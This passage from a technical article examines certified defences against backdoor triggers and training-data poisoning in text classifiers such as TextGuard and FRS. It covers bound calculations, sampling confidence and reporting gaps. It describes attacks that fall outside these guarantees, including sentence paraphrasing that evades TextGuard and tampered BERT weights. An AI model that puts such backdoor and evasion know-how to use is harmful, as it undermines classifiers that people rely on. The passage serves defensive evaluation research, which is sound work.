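| 3 | 12.3% | 8.2% |

The right-hand column is therefore a better estimate of how much stays certified under a 10% attacker. This attacker still picks harmless posts at random, and one who relabelled posts that share common harmless words might do more damage.

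Developers who have already trained an ensemble can avoid this problem by counting its votes on trusted test texts without the trigger, though Pei and colleagues don't propose this. Those votes already reflect any wrong labels in the training data. Adding t trigger words to a test text changes the fragments of at most t groups, so at most t votes can change, and both the individual formula and the joint algorithm still work. The resulting bound applies to this ensemble, whichever labels the attacker chose. A research paper can't provide this bound in advance because it depends on the developers' own training data.

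### Attacks outside the proof

TextGuard's proof does not cover the grammatical attack that defeated BKI, because that attack paraphrases whole sentences and no small set of trigger words describes all its changes.

In tests on HSOL with mixed-label poisoning, the attack succeeded against the refined version of TextGuard 44.2% of the time at a 10% poisoning rate, and about 60% of the time at 20% and 30%. When Pei and colleagues stopped giving every base classifier the whole test text, which brings the defence closer to the certified version, the success rate at 10% poisoning rose to 87.4%, and only about one harmless post in eight was still classified correctly. This doesn't contradict the proved minimum of 56.2%, which covers only one-word triggers, but reading that figure as "56.2% under any attack" would be badly misleading.

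TextGuard's published figures assume that nobody has tampered with the weights of the downloaded BERT model. An ensemble built on a tampered copy may make more mistakes even without a trigger. In the FRS paper's tests on SST-2, TextGuard's accuracy on clean text was 75.0%, 76.1% and 85.6% under three such attacks. Adding the trigger lowered accuracy by only another 9.7, 4.7 and 1.5 points, respectively.

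Counting the votes of the finished ensemble also helps here. Every base classifier may contain the backdoor, but in the certified version, a trigger word in a test text reaches only one of them. The refined version lacks this protection because it doesn't divide the test text.

### Guarantees that depend on sampling

TextGuard's bound does not depend on chance, because training uses a fixed seed. Other methods estimate the result of a much larger vote from a sample of votes, and the estimate can be wrong.

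Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, certify the vote that would result from training on every possible random sample of k training examples. There are far too many samples for that, so they train N base classifiers and calculate a lower bound on the winning label's true share of the vote. For attacks that only modify training examples, and leaving out tiny rounding terms, the number of poisoned examples that a prediction withstands is

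r = n × (1 − (1 − (p − q) ÷ 2)^(1/k)) − 1, rounded up

Here n is the size of the training set, p is a lower bound on the winner's share, and q is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Suppose n is 60,000, as on MNIST, k is 100, and all 1,000 base classifiers agree. With an allowed error of 0.1% divided among the ten labels, p is 99.1% and q is 0.9%, so the prediction withstands 403 modified examples.

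The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image separately, so about ten certificates could be wrong across 10,000 test images. If w certificates are wrong, the certified count overstates the number of surviving predictions by at most w, whether the images are certified individually or jointly. But claiming 99.9% confidence in the reported accuracy requires 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are right at once.

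Schuchardt and colleagues limit the chance of any error among their joint certificates with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of predictions. They note that Holm's correction is strictly better when the calculation needs only the probability of one particular label. It also limits the chance of any error, but it is less strict once some certificates have passed.

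The cost of the correction depends on the number of votes. The table gives the lower bound on the winner's share when the sampled votes are unanimous:

| Method | Error allowed for each input | Error divided across the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging, 1,000 votes, 10,000 images | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| FRS, 20 votes, 1,821 SST-2 sentences | 86.1% | 59.1% |

For bagging, the corrected certificate still withstands 393 modified examples, down from 403. For FRS, which the paper describes as having 95% confidence for each text, the correction removes most of the guarantee. FRS certifies a prediction only if the lower bound stays above 50% after subtracting the probability that it failed to randomise the whole trigger. With a nine-token trigger and a lower bound of 86.1%, FRS must have a more than 95% chance of randomising each trigger token. With a lower bound of 59.1%, that chance must be almost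 99%.

The FRS guarantee also requires the smoothed model to give a clean text the same label as an untampered model would, which the paper says holds approximately. The trigger must also lie in the part of the text that a search procedure has marked as suspicious. If the search misses the trigger, the guarantee no longer applies, however many votes the researchers collect.

*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) also uses randomized smoothing to certify language models against backdoor triggers. To compare its certified accuracies with TextGuard's, a reader again needs to know the confidence level and whether it applies to each text or to the whole test set.

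### Several ensembles behind one curve

For HSOL with 10% mixed-label poisoning and a one-word trigger, the TextGuard paper reports 60.1% with three groups and 56.2% with seven. The two figures are in separate tables, and only an appendix gives the number of groups used for the 60.1% figure.

Taking the higher figure at each trigger size would combine the three-group result for one-word triggers with the seven-group results for longer ones, producing a curve that no single ensemble achieves. Developers must choose the number of groups before they know what trigger an attacker will use. Pei and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting a separate curve for each number of groups.

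The highest of several lower bounds is valid if they all describe the same ensemble, because the ensemble's worst-case accuracy is at least as high as each of them. If the bounds depend on sampling, the confidence level has to cover all of them jointly.

The FRS paper averages its results over five runs with different random seeds, which is good practice for measuring a method. But a mean certified accuracy of 50% doesn't guarantee 50% for any particular run, so someone deploying one of the five models needs that model's own figure.

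### What papers tend to leave out

In their review of backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues also found that basic measurements were often missing. Only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences had their clean accuracy reported, and only about 5% had their running time reported. They then repeated one attack ten times against each of a set of defences. Clean accuracy was stable for most, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half. They recommend that papers report the average and spread of repeated runs, the effect of a defence when there is no attack, and results obtained with equal tuning effort for every method.

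The review's experiments cover only images and measure attacks, not certificates, but the problem it describes with inconsistent metrics also affects text. For one attack on SST-2, the FRS paper gives TextGuard an accuracy of 65.2% on triggered texts and an attack success rate of 52.6%. These add up to more than 100%, which is possible with two labels only if the success rate includes texts that already belonged to the target class, for which the target label is correct. Pei and colleagues exclude such texts, so the two papers' success rates aren't comparable.

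A paper that reports a certified accuracy should therefore give:

- the unit of the budget, and what the attacker may do to the training texts, labels, test inputs and model weights
- the type of bound, individual or joint, for every method in a comparison
- the number of labels that actually changed and how the researchers chose them
- the classes of test inputs that count, with ordinary accuracy on all classes
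- the confidence level, if any, and whether it covers one input or the whole test set
- a separate curve for each trained ensemble, with its number of groups and the spread across seeds and hash functions
- every base classifier's vote on every test input, which for HSOL with seven groups is only 17,395 labels and lets readers compute both bounds themselves
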